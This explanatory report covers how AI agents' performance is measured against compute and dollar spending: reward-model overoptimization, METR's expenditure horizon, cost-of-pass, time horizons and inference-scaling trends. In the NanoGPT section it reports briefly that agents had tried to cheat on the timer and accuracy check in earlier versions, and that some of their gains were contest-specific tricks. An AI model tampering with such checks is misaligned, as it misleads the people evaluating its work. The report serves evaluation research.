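$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a' - b' \ln d)$$

where the constants depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$. For a single method, divergence was therefore a useful scale.

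Divergence didn't work as a common unit for best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence to achieve the same improvement. The divergence of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of $N$, whereas in reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some changes to a model, such as a new preference between two equally good synonyms, add divergence without affecting the reward. A small, well-aimed change can have a large effect on behavior while adding very little divergence. Gao and colleagues concluded against using divergence to compare amounts of optimization between methods. When they compared the two methods by proxy score, the results looked more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score.

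Later results support that conclusion. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems and found that a stronger penalty on divergence produced the same training reward with less divergence. How far a model diverges to reach a given reward therefore depends on the settings, even within reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but a shared formula doesn't mean that a nat of divergence is equally hard to achieve with each method.

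Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also consider the amount of preference data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a divergence of $K$ nats can raise the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For the best of 1,000 draws, this limit is $3.44\sigma$ and the actual gain is about $3.24\sigma$. Best-of-N therefore achieves nearly the largest gain possible for its divergence, which helps explain why reinforcement learning looked so wasteful by comparison.

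The data set another limit. With $M$ comparisons between answers, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

so extra divergence stops helping once $K$ passes about $\ln M$. Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels contained no errors, the square root of $\ln M$ accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score, though $\ln M$ itself fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The results held for best-of-N and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers. Aouad and colleagues did not test actual policy training, where Gao and colleagues had found the extra divergence.

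Divergence has proved more useful as a measure of how much a model has changed. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The two did about equally well on a new task, but reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, determined how much the model forgot. Reinforcement learning tended to find solutions with low divergence, while fine-tuning could end up arbitrarily far from the original model.

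## How can performance and spending be reported together?

The fullest way to report an agent's performance and spending together is to publish its whole score curve. Most readers want a single number, but any single number leaves out part of the curve. In July 2026, METR listed the main ways of turning a score curve into a number and explained when each works. Two of them, the fixed-budget and fixed-target measures, are the vertical and horizontal comparisons that *Benchmarking in Optimization* described in 2020.

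Suppose a company wants to make a program run faster, and the score is the percentage increase in the program's speed. Spending $x$ dollars on an AI agent or on a human programmer gives the scores

$$s_A(x) = \frac{\sqrt{x}}{2}, \qquad s_H(x) = \frac{x}{100}$$

The first $100 spent on the agent yields a 5% gain, compared with 1% for the first $100 spent on the programmer. Returns on the agent then diminish, while returns on the programmer stay constant. METR draws its curves in roughly this shape because agents tend to beat people on small budgets and lose to them on large ones, though it notes that this could change.

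### Measuring an agent on its own

The usual practice is to choose a budget $\bar{x}$ and report the score $s_A(\bar{x})$, for example that the agent scores 10% with $400. This score always exists, and it is nearly all anyone needs to know if the curve flattens early. If the curve keeps rising, a different budget may reverse the ranking of two agents, as it did with the guesser and the planner. In a real example from *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (2020), artificial immune systems, a family of search methods, typically take longer than evolutionary algorithms to find the best solution but can provably do better when the budget is fairly small.

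An evaluator can instead keep raising the budget until the score stops improving, and report the score at that *plateau*. The agent in the example has no plateau, because $\sqrt{x}/2$ never stops growing. In practice, evaluators stop when further gains fall below a threshold they choose. With a threshold of one percentage point per additional $100, they spend $625 and report 12.5%. With a threshold of half a point, they spend $2,500 and report 25%.

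A fixed-target measure gives the least spending needed to reach a chosen score $\bar{s}$, written $s_A^{-1}(\bar{s})$. The agent needs $400 to reach 10% and $1,600 to reach 20%. Researchers who track the falling price of AI use this measure. It would describe progress completely if each new model cut the cost of everything its predecessor could do by the same proportion. But a new model may reach scores that the old one could not reach at any price, and for those scores the old model has no finite cost to compare.

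When a curve doesn't flatten, it can be more useful to report how fast the score rises. On some curves, each doubling of spending adds the same number of points. On others, including this agent's, each doubling multiplies the score by the same factor, and economists describe such a curve by its *elasticity*:

$$\frac{d \ln s_A}{d \ln x} = \frac{1}{2}$$

With an elasticity of one half, doubling the spending raises the score by about 41%. A single elasticity can summarize a curve only if the curve has a regular shape, and many don't. It also leaves out the curve's level, so an agent that scored half as much at every budget would have the same elasticity.

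Finally, someone who knows what the score is worth can subtract the cost. If $U(s, x)$ is the value of getting score $s$ for $x$ dollars, METR's *expenditure-adjusted score* $\hat{s}$ is the free score that would be just as good as using the agent with the best possible budget:

$$U(\hat{s}, 0) = \max_{x \geq 0} U(s_A(x), x)$$

Suppose each 1% of speed is worth $100 to the company. Its best budget is $625, which gains 12.5%, worth $1,250. That leaves $625 after costs, which is equivalent to a 6.25% gain, so the adjusted score is 6.25%. If each 1% is worth only $40, the best budget is $100 and the adjusted score is 2.5%. The measure requires a dollar value for the score, and it is undefined if each extra dollar always returns more than a dollar, because there is then no best budget.

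When the score is a chance of success, equal gains may not be equally valuable. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. One remedy is to count the "nines" of reliability, $-\log_{10}(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. This gives 1 for 90%, 2 for 99% and 3 for 99.9%.

### Comparing an agent with people

METR's other measures compare the agent's curve with a human curve. This requires expressing agent and human spending in the same unit, usually dollars, and the total should include the cost of experiments as well as wages and tokens. The table shows these measures for the example.

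| Spent on the agent | Agent's score | Human spending for the same score | Saving | Human cost divided by agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5% | $500 | $400 | 5 |
| $400 | 10% | $1,000 | $600 | 2.5 |
| $625 | 12.5% | $1,250 | $625 | 2 |
| $2,500 | 25% | $2,500 | $0 | 1 |
| $10,000 | 50% | $5,000 | −$5,000 | 0.5 |

The third column is *human-equivalent spending*, $s_H^{-1}(s_A(\bar{x}))$. It is easy to understand, but it is undefined if no person could match the agent's score. It also requires measuring the human curve over a wide range, which can be much harder than measuring one point.

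The last column is *human-relative cost*, $s_H^{-1}(\bar{s}) / s_A^{-1}(\bar{s})$. This ratio is the same at every score only if multiplying all the spending on one curve by a constant gives the other curve. Here it falls from 5 to 0.5, so someone could truthfully report that the agent costs a fifth as much as a programmer or twice as much, depending on the score they chose. Unlike some of the other measures, human-relative cost remains useful if agents come to beat people at every budget.

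The *expenditure horizon* is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget:

$$\sup\{x \geq 0 : s_A(x) \geq s_H(x)\}$$

In the example, the horizon is $2,500. If the agent were ahead at every budget, there would be no finite horizon. The horizon is unstable when the two curves have similar slopes where they cross, because a small error in either curve moves the crossing a long way. Even in this example, if the programmer charged $110 instead of $100 for each 1%, the horizon would be $3,025, so a 10% error in the human price changes the result by 21%.

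A company that spent the whole $2,500 on the agent would save nothing, since a programmer would have achieved the same for the same money. The greatest saving is

$$\max_{x \geq 0} \left\{ s_H^{-1}(s_A(x)) - x \right\}$$

which is $625, after spending $625 on the agent. Beyond that point, another dollar gains more from the programmer, provided that the programmer can carry on from the agent's work at the usual rate. METR considers the saving closer to the agent's economic value but finds the horizon easier to explain and to estimate.

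The company couldn't avoid diminishing returns by restarting the agent for every $100. METR compares improvements to apples on a tree. If an agent can reach only the low branches, a second run finds most of the low apples already gone.

### Cost-of-pass

For tasks that an agent can simply retry until it succeeds, there is an especially simple fixed-target measure. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the average cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds:

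$$v = \frac{C}{R}$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $R$, the first success takes $1/R$ attempts on average, so $v$ is the expected cost of a correct solution.

Suppose one agent costs $1 per try and succeeds 20% of the time, while another costs $3 per try and succeeds 75% of the time. A solution costs $5 on average with the $1 agent and $4 with the $3 agent, so the $3 agent is the better choice for anyone who can keep trying until the task is done. With a budget of only $1, the $1 agent is better, because it has a 20% chance of success and the budget doesn't cover a try by the other. With a budget of $3, one try by the $3 agent has a 75% chance of success, compared with 49% for three tries by the $1 agent.

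Optimization researchers already had a similar calculation, called *expected running time*. *Benchmarking in Optimization* describes it as the total time of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Suppose ten runs have a limit of 100 seconds, and five succeed after 20 seconds while five fail. The total is 600 seconds, so the expected running time is 120 seconds. A common alternative counts each failure as ten times the limit and averages over all the runs, which gives 510 seconds. Counting each failure as twice the limit gives 110 seconds. The result can therefore depend more on how the evaluator counts failures than on the agent.

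Dividing by the success rate also requires independent tries at the same problem. If an agent always solves the easiest fifth of a test and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 20%, but a thousand more tries won't solve a hard problem. Erol and colleagues therefore calculate the cost for each problem separately. The cost is infinite for a problem the model never solves, so they allow a human expert to take over wherever the expert is cheaper:

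$$V_p = \min\left( \min_m \frac{C_m(p)}{R_m(p)},\; C_{\text{expert}}(p) \right)$$

Here $p$ is a problem and $m$ is a model. In the example with easy and hard problems, if a try costs $1 and an expert charges $20, the average is $16.20 per problem.

The result can depend mostly on what the expert charges. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, OpenAI's o3-mini was right 77% of the time at about two cents per try. With an expert as the fallback, the average cost was $2.03 per problem, nearly all of it for problems that o3-mini never solved. When Erol and colleagues used Indian pay rates instead, the average fell to $0.49. They also made only eight attempts at each problem, which isn't enough to tell a hard problem from one the model can't solve, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails all eight 43% of the time.

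A comparison of ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025 shows why neither accuracy nor price alone is enough to compare models. For adding two-digit numbers, GPT-4o mini was right 99.9% of the time and cost about $0.00005 per correct answer. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, was right every time but cost about 350 times as much. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 cost the least of the ten at $8.07 per question, including the expert's share of the cost, while GPT-4o mini cost $25.38.

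Erol and colleagues also tried taking a majority vote among three or four answers from the same model, but this didn't reduce the cost on any of their six main tests. Three answers cost three times as much as one, so the vote would have to triple the success rate to break even, which is impossible for a model that is already right more than a third of the time. Voting may still be worthwhile for someone who can't tell which answer is right, or who needs an answer quickly, since the model can produce all the votes at once.

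Cost-of-pass makes the large assumption that correct answers can be recognised at no cost. Erol and colleagues demonstrated the problem by telling a small model to answer multiple-choice questions at random. It appeared to solve GPQA Diamond for $0.0002 per question, far less than any model that tried to work out the answers. Including the cost of checking answers helps. If each check costs $2, the $1 agent costs $15 per solution and the $3 agent costs $6.67.

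METR describes another rule, from the GDPval benchmark of professional work, that suits a manager better. The manager tries the model once, pays an expert to review the result, and pays a person to do the task if the result is bad. If the review costs $5 and the human work costs $50, the average total cost per task is $46 with the $1 agent and $20.50 with the $3 agent.

### Where the time horizon fits

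METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases the measure on 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful human attempts, or a researcher's estimate for the 21 tasks that nobody attempted. Each AI agent made about eight attempts at each task. On tasks with a continuous score, an attempt counts as a success if it reaches a threshold based on human performance.

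Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to each agent's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task in human time, $\beta$ is how steeply success falls with length, and $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. An agent with a one-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.86 has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour one. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

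The time people need for a task is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points to simple spatial tasks that people do more easily than AI systems, and to other tasks that would take people extremely long but that AI systems do quickly. When Kwa and colleagues scrambled the file names in a research task, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original wording had led o1 to search for a report title that didn't appear in the files. The time also depends on who does the task. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a program's regular maintainers to fix the same problems.

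The human time measures a task's difficulty and doesn't determine how many tokens the agent may use. Kwa and colleagues set the token limits high enough for success rates to plateau, and most models stopped improving far below the limit. For those models, the time horizon measures plateau performance on a scale of human time, and a higher token limit would have changed little.

If an agent's performance does not plateau as spending rises, its horizon is different at every budget. Suppose a person needs eight hours for a task, which costs $1,200 at $150 an hour. An agent completes tasks of this length 30% of the time with $20, 50% with $300 and 70% with $5,000. Its horizon is then below eight hours at $20, exactly eight hours at $300 and above eight hours at $5,000. The agent would look most capable at $5,000, although it would be spending about four times as much as the person. Two agents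 with equal horizons could also differ a hundredfold in cost.

METR suggests that spending the same on the agent as on the person is a natural choice. A low cap can also make it possible to measure a time horizon. METR quotes AISI's explanation that without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI's agents succeeded too often for it to calculate one.

### The NanoGPT experiment

METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon with a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants may change the training method, but the hardware (eight Nvidia H100 chips) and the required accuracy stay the same, which makes this a fixed task. An earlier analysis by METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, during which the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

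To draw the human curve, METR interviewed two contributors about six of their records. These took 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussions. The model's estimates were too low for the six known cases, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58 and arrived at about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The price of each 1% seemed stable as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so METR drew the human curve as a straight line.

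METR's estimate of the hours worked rests on weak evidence. For one record, the contributor remembered 40 hours of work and the model estimated about seven. One contributor also reported around 500 hours of thinking and discussion over the year, which METR's estimate leaves out. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, those hours would add about 28 to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average.

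METR then started agents from record 78, when training took 85.56 seconds. Each agent had five days and 32 H100 chips for its experiments, and could spend up to $10,000, including model use and computing time. The software prompted the agents to continue when they tried to stop early. It also protected the timer and the accuracy check, because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions.

Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tests many programs will find some that only seem faster. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. If all of them had been equally fast, the luckiest would still have looked about three standard deviations faster than average. METR therefore did at least 40 more runs of every program that an agent claimed was an improvement. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving them with a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between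 $600 and $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 having the longest and GPT-5.5 reaching $2,300.

Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.3% faster when it reached its horizon of $3,300, and about 1.5% faster by the end of its run. The rest of its budget therefore bought only about 0.2 percentage points, a gain that human contributors would have provided for around $500. METR compares the horizons with the $250,000 of human work that it estimates had gone into the contest, and concludes that agents working alone had made little difference to it.

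The dollar figures depend heavily on the human price:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At a human price of $1,000 per 1%, GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead, and Opus 4.8's horizon is less than a twenty-fifth of METR's main estimate. As METR expected, the speed-up at the horizon is more stable than the horizon itself. When the human price rises to $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon more than quadruples, but its speed-up rises only from 1.3% to 1.4%. When the price falls to $1,000, the speed-up drops to 0.12%, about an eleventh of its earlier value, but the horizon falls more proportionally. The $14,400 is more than any agent was allowed to spend, so the figure presumably relies on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have stayed at its final score.

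The agents' curves include the cost of experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of most agents' spending, while the human curve leaves out computing costs. The two contributors had each used only $3,000 to $4,000 of computing across all their records, so including it would raise the cost of the human work only a little. METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully, but it doubts that a cheaper setup would change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' curves had largely flattened.

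The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from improvements good enough to accept. He rejected tricks that were too specific to this contest, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached the required accuracy. He called most of the agents' changes "fiddling with knobs", though he liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how training data reaches the chips.

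How well agents do also depends on what they and earlier contributors have already done. When METR started agents from a much older record, some used improvements that people had made after that record, and Opus 4.7 openly called these improvements known. None of the models seemed to have information about the records after 78. However, record 78 already included at least one improvement made by AI, which left fewer easy gains, and METR couldn't rule out that developers had trained their models on this contest.

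METR tested agents working alone, but a person and an agent working together might do better than either would separately. METR warns that the method suits problems where progress comes in small, regular steps and is cheap to check, which is not true of much AI research. The results may already be out of date for the strongest systems. The Decoder's article on the expenditure horizon, *METR introduces a new metric...*, notes that the trial didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and that Anthropic claims Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends, which could lengthen its horizon.

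## Do AI systems spend more because tasks are larger or because each task takes more effort?

AI agents can complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago, and they use far more compute on each one. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in December 2025 that the number of tokens a system generates per task had grown about 100,000-fold in seven years. Longer tasks made some of that growth unavoidable, because a week of programming takes more steps than a minute of it. But a system can also use more tokens on a task of the same size, either to succeed more often or to complete a task it would otherwise fail.

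### What extra compute buys

The simplest way to spend more on a task is to attempt it repeatedly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt at each. Five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the issues, while one attempt per issue by GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24%.

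Repeated attempts help much less on problems that a model hardly ever solves. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 86% of them with 10,000 attempts each.

The benefit of repetition also depends on having a way to recognise the right answer. Software tests can do this for programs, but the mathematics problems had no such check. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote or with a reward model. With the same hundredfold increase in attempts, the larger improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

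Those models are long out of date, and today's agents do much of their extra work inside one long attempt, running programs and correcting their mistakes. The AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured both uses of compute. It tested 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on seven benchmarks, though not every model was run on every benchmark. An attempt could use between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the history of an attempt grew too long, the model summarised the earlier parts and continued. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the runs on the five main benchmarks it was told after each answer whether that answer was right.

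The table gives results for those five benchmarks, averaged over six models. The last two columns compare one long attempt with ten short ones that together use the same number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain from the higher limit | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 62.5% | 65.3% |
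| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual limits are already generous. That explanation doesn't apply to HealthBench, where the models had over 600 times the usual limit and gained almost nothing.

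Splitting the budget into ten attempts helps most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, but the ten attempts count as a success if any one of them succeeds, which again assumes that somebody can pick out the right answer. Splitting helps only if each attempt is long enough to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts began to outperform one at a total of about 219,000 tokens, whereas on SWE-Bench Pro this took at least 23 million. Newer models gained less from splitting than older ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones.

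McFadyen and colleagues treated a score curve as flat if, at the token limit, it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten that tried AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, two of the five models had levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed unable to get any further. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

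A flat curve doesn't prove that more compute is useless. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, over 90% of unsuccessful attempts ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, and very few ran out of tokens. Different software might have pushed the models to try something else. Time limits can also distort comparisons by making a slower harness look considerably worse. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that a longer time limit on Terminal-Bench closed most of the gap between two harnesses, Codex and Terminus-2.

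### What newer models do with it

McFadyen and colleagues also compared generations of models, task by task. They defined reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, not the difficulty of the hardest task it solves. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this comparison, and they solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on all but HealthBench. They used fewer output tokens per solved task on four benchmarks, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

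A newer model's average includes harder tasks that its predecessor never solved, which could hide a gain in efficiency. McFadyen and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tasks that every model could solve and found similar savings on the four benchmarks. This suggests that a newer model tends to need fewer tokens, or about as many, for a task that older models could already solve, although a higher price per token could cancel the saving.

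Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) give more weight to efficiency in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which METR (2026) quotes. They think newer models are improving in both ways, since these models progress faster at small budgets and keep going where older ones stall. The two papers disagree only slightly, as McFadyen and colleagues found their largest efficiency gain on cyber tasks, and the papers' data overlap.

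### The share of the human cost

If newer models don't need more tokens for the same task, spending may have risen because the tasks have grown. Ryan Greenblatt made this argument for Redwood Research in February 2026. He pointed out that the cost of using AI can rise because agents complete tasks that would also cost more to give to a person, or because agents cost more relative to a person doing the same task. He uses the term *inference scaling* only for the second.

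Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, and an agent's time horizon grows from one hour to four. If a task at the horizon used to cost $10 and now costs $40, the agent still costs 10% as much as the person. It spends four times as much because there is four times as much work. If the longer task costs $320 instead, the agent has gone from 10% of the human cost to 80%. Another step like that would take it to 640%, and hardly anyone would pay. Progress that keeps the agent's share of the human cost constant can go on indefinitely, but progress that raises the share stops being useful once the agent costs as much as the person it replaces.

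Greenblatt pictures this as a curve of the longest task an agent can do at each budget, on logarithmic axes. For people, the curve is by definition a straight line with a slope of 1, since twice the hours cost twice the wages. He expects an agent's curve to start out parallel to the human line, at a lower cost, and then to flatten as extra compute helps less and less. A more capable model shifts the curve slightly towards lower costs, but its main effect is to keep the curve straight up to longer tasks. Along the straight part, the agent's cost stays the same fraction of the human cost as tasks get longer.

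His plots use invented data, as he says, so they illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it. He suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came from extending the straight part. He allowed for exceptions, such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on much more compute relative to the human cost. Where results are easy to check, he also expected a long stretch of worse but still useful returns, in which eight times as much compute might double the time horizon.

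### Ord's case that effort is rising

Ord had reached a gloomier view in October 2025. His *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had trained to reason at length, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model it started from. He estimated how well the newer model would do with only as many tokens as the older one used. He attributed the improvement at that token count to the training itself, and any further improvement to reasoning for longer, in some cases up to 30 times as long.

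| Test | Gain with the same number of tokens | Further gain from longer reasoning | Longer reasoning's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Both models answered the same questions, so the extra tokens in this comparison came from more effort per task rather than larger tasks.

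However, the percentages depend on the order of the two steps. If we first gave the older model 30 times as many tokens, it would probably gain little, because nobody had trained it to use them, and we would then attribute nearly all of the improvement to the training. Ord recognises that one effect of the training was to make long reasoning productive. His figures are more useful for showing what a buyer would have missed by refusing to pay for longer answers, which on MATH level 5 was 82% of the improvement. The figures also come from one pair of models from one company, and Ord wanted to see the same analysis for others.

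In his December article, Ord examined agents and the cost of long tasks. He defined an agent's *hourly cost* as what it spends on a task at its time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task. For this, he used a METR chart that shows how each agent's horizon grows with its budget. He didn't use METR's total spending because METR runs its agents well past their plateau.

He looked for the point on each curve where the hourly cost is lowest, which he calls the *sweet spot*. It was 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $40 for OpenAI's o3, against $120 for a human software engineer. (Ord describes the sweet spot as exactly where diminishing returns set in. It is actually where the average return is highest, and the return on each extra dollar starts falling earlier.)

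Past the sweet spot, the hourly cost climbs quickly. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. A task 2.7 times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, or $525 for an attempt that fails half the time.

The models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and near the plateau. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend depends partly on spending that can't keep growing. If he is right, agents will be able to do a task some time before anyone can afford to use them for it, and the delay will get longer.

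The evidence is thin, as he partly concedes. The prices for OpenAI's models seem to have been estimates, and he suspected they were several times too high. He compared few models and listed a plot of hourly cost against release date as work still to do. Without that plot, we can't tell whether costs rose over time or differed between companies. Grok 4 had the same lowest hourly cost as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it came out well after.

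### Comparing the two growth rates

A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested settling the matter by checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do. Suppose the cost of a task at the horizon doubles every $T_c$ months, the horizon doubles every $T_h$ months, and human wages stay the same. After $t$ months, the agent's share of the human cost has changed by a factor of

$$2^{\,t/T_c \;-\; t/T_h}$$

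If costs and horizons both double every six months, the share stays constant. If costs instead double every four months, then after a year costs have risen eightfold and horizons fourfold, so the share has doubled.

The closest thing to the right data comes from AISI. It found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to succeed at each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks, and compared this with how long the task takes a skilled person. The tokens rose with human time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1, so a task ten times as long takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Tokens per hour of human time therefore stay the same or fall as tasks get longer, as expected on the straight part of Greenblatt's curve.

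This fit somewhat understates how many tokens the longest tasks need. It counts only the successful run that used the fewest tokens, which leaves out the tokens spent on failures. The longest tasks are also ones that only recent models can do, and if those models are more efficient, the line will rise less steeply than it would for any single model. AISI's rule of thumb is much steeper than its fit. It puts a minute's work at thousands of tokens, an hour's at millions and a week's at billions. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so with a power of at most 1 the tokens should rise no more than 2,400-fold, but under the rule of thumb they rise closer to a million-fold.

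There is also some evidence from single agents. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) had agents lay out electronic circuits and found that OpenAI's models made more tool calls on circuits with more components, with rank correlations of about 0.66 and 0.68. Some other agents spent a lot of time even on the small circuits. High spending can also mean that an agent is bad at the task. GLM-5.3 used 34.5 million tokens per task for an average score of 0.48, while GPT-6 Astra used 11.2 million and scored 0.75.

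AISI's figures show the bend in the curve too. For the best current models on its cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Twenty times the tokens bought seven times the length. The allowance per hour of human work went from 1.25 million tokens to about 3.6 million, so an evaluator who always used the larger limit would be paying up to nearly three times as much per hour. (These are limits, and many attempts use less.)

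The trend over time matters most for the dispute, and AISI's data on it somewhat favour Greenblatt. Even with the limit held at 2.5 million tokens per task, time horizons on AISI's cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Larger token limits can't have caused that, though newer models may have used more of the allowance or cost more per token. Ord is still partly right. Among models released in the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so the fastest progress is available only to people who pay for the extra tokens. AISI's data also cover only one kind of task and measure tokens, whereas Ord asked METR to compare costs in dollars for many models over several years.

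### Are the returns only logarithmic?

Companies often show the benefits of inference compute on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, where a straight line means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, also by Ord, warns that this kind of chart makes the returns look better than they are. Ord adds that simply running a model repeatedly produces similar lines, so the chart for OpenAI's o1 couldn't establish that the model used a cleverer method. He guessed that it did, because otherwise it wouldn't have taken so long to develop.

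A straight line can also appear on these charts when the agent has no diminishing returns on any task. Suppose a benchmark has four tasks, which take a person 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes, and an agent needs 10,000 tokens for each minute of human work. With 10,000 tokens it completes one task, and every tenfold increase completes one more, raising its score by 25 points. This looks like logarithmic returns, even though the agent uses the same number of tokens per minute of human work on every task. The chart would look the same whether larger budgets let the agent finish larger tasks or only let it try harder at small ones. AISI thinks the first helps explain why its curves keep rising smoothly.

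To study effort alone, we need to keep the task fixed and ask whether an agent does better than plain repetition. Suppose one side makes $N$ independent attempts and submits the best, while the other side makes one. Each of the $N+1$ attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first side is favoured $N$ to 1. The Elo system, which rates chess players, counts tenfold odds as 400 points. Repetition therefore gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, as long as someone can identify the best attempt.

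*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) applied this yardstick to four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving over the whole range. At first, a longer session could gain more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing used tokens better than repetition would. Later the gains fell below 400 points, and starting new sessions became more efficient than continuing the old one. Where this happened varied with the system and the task.

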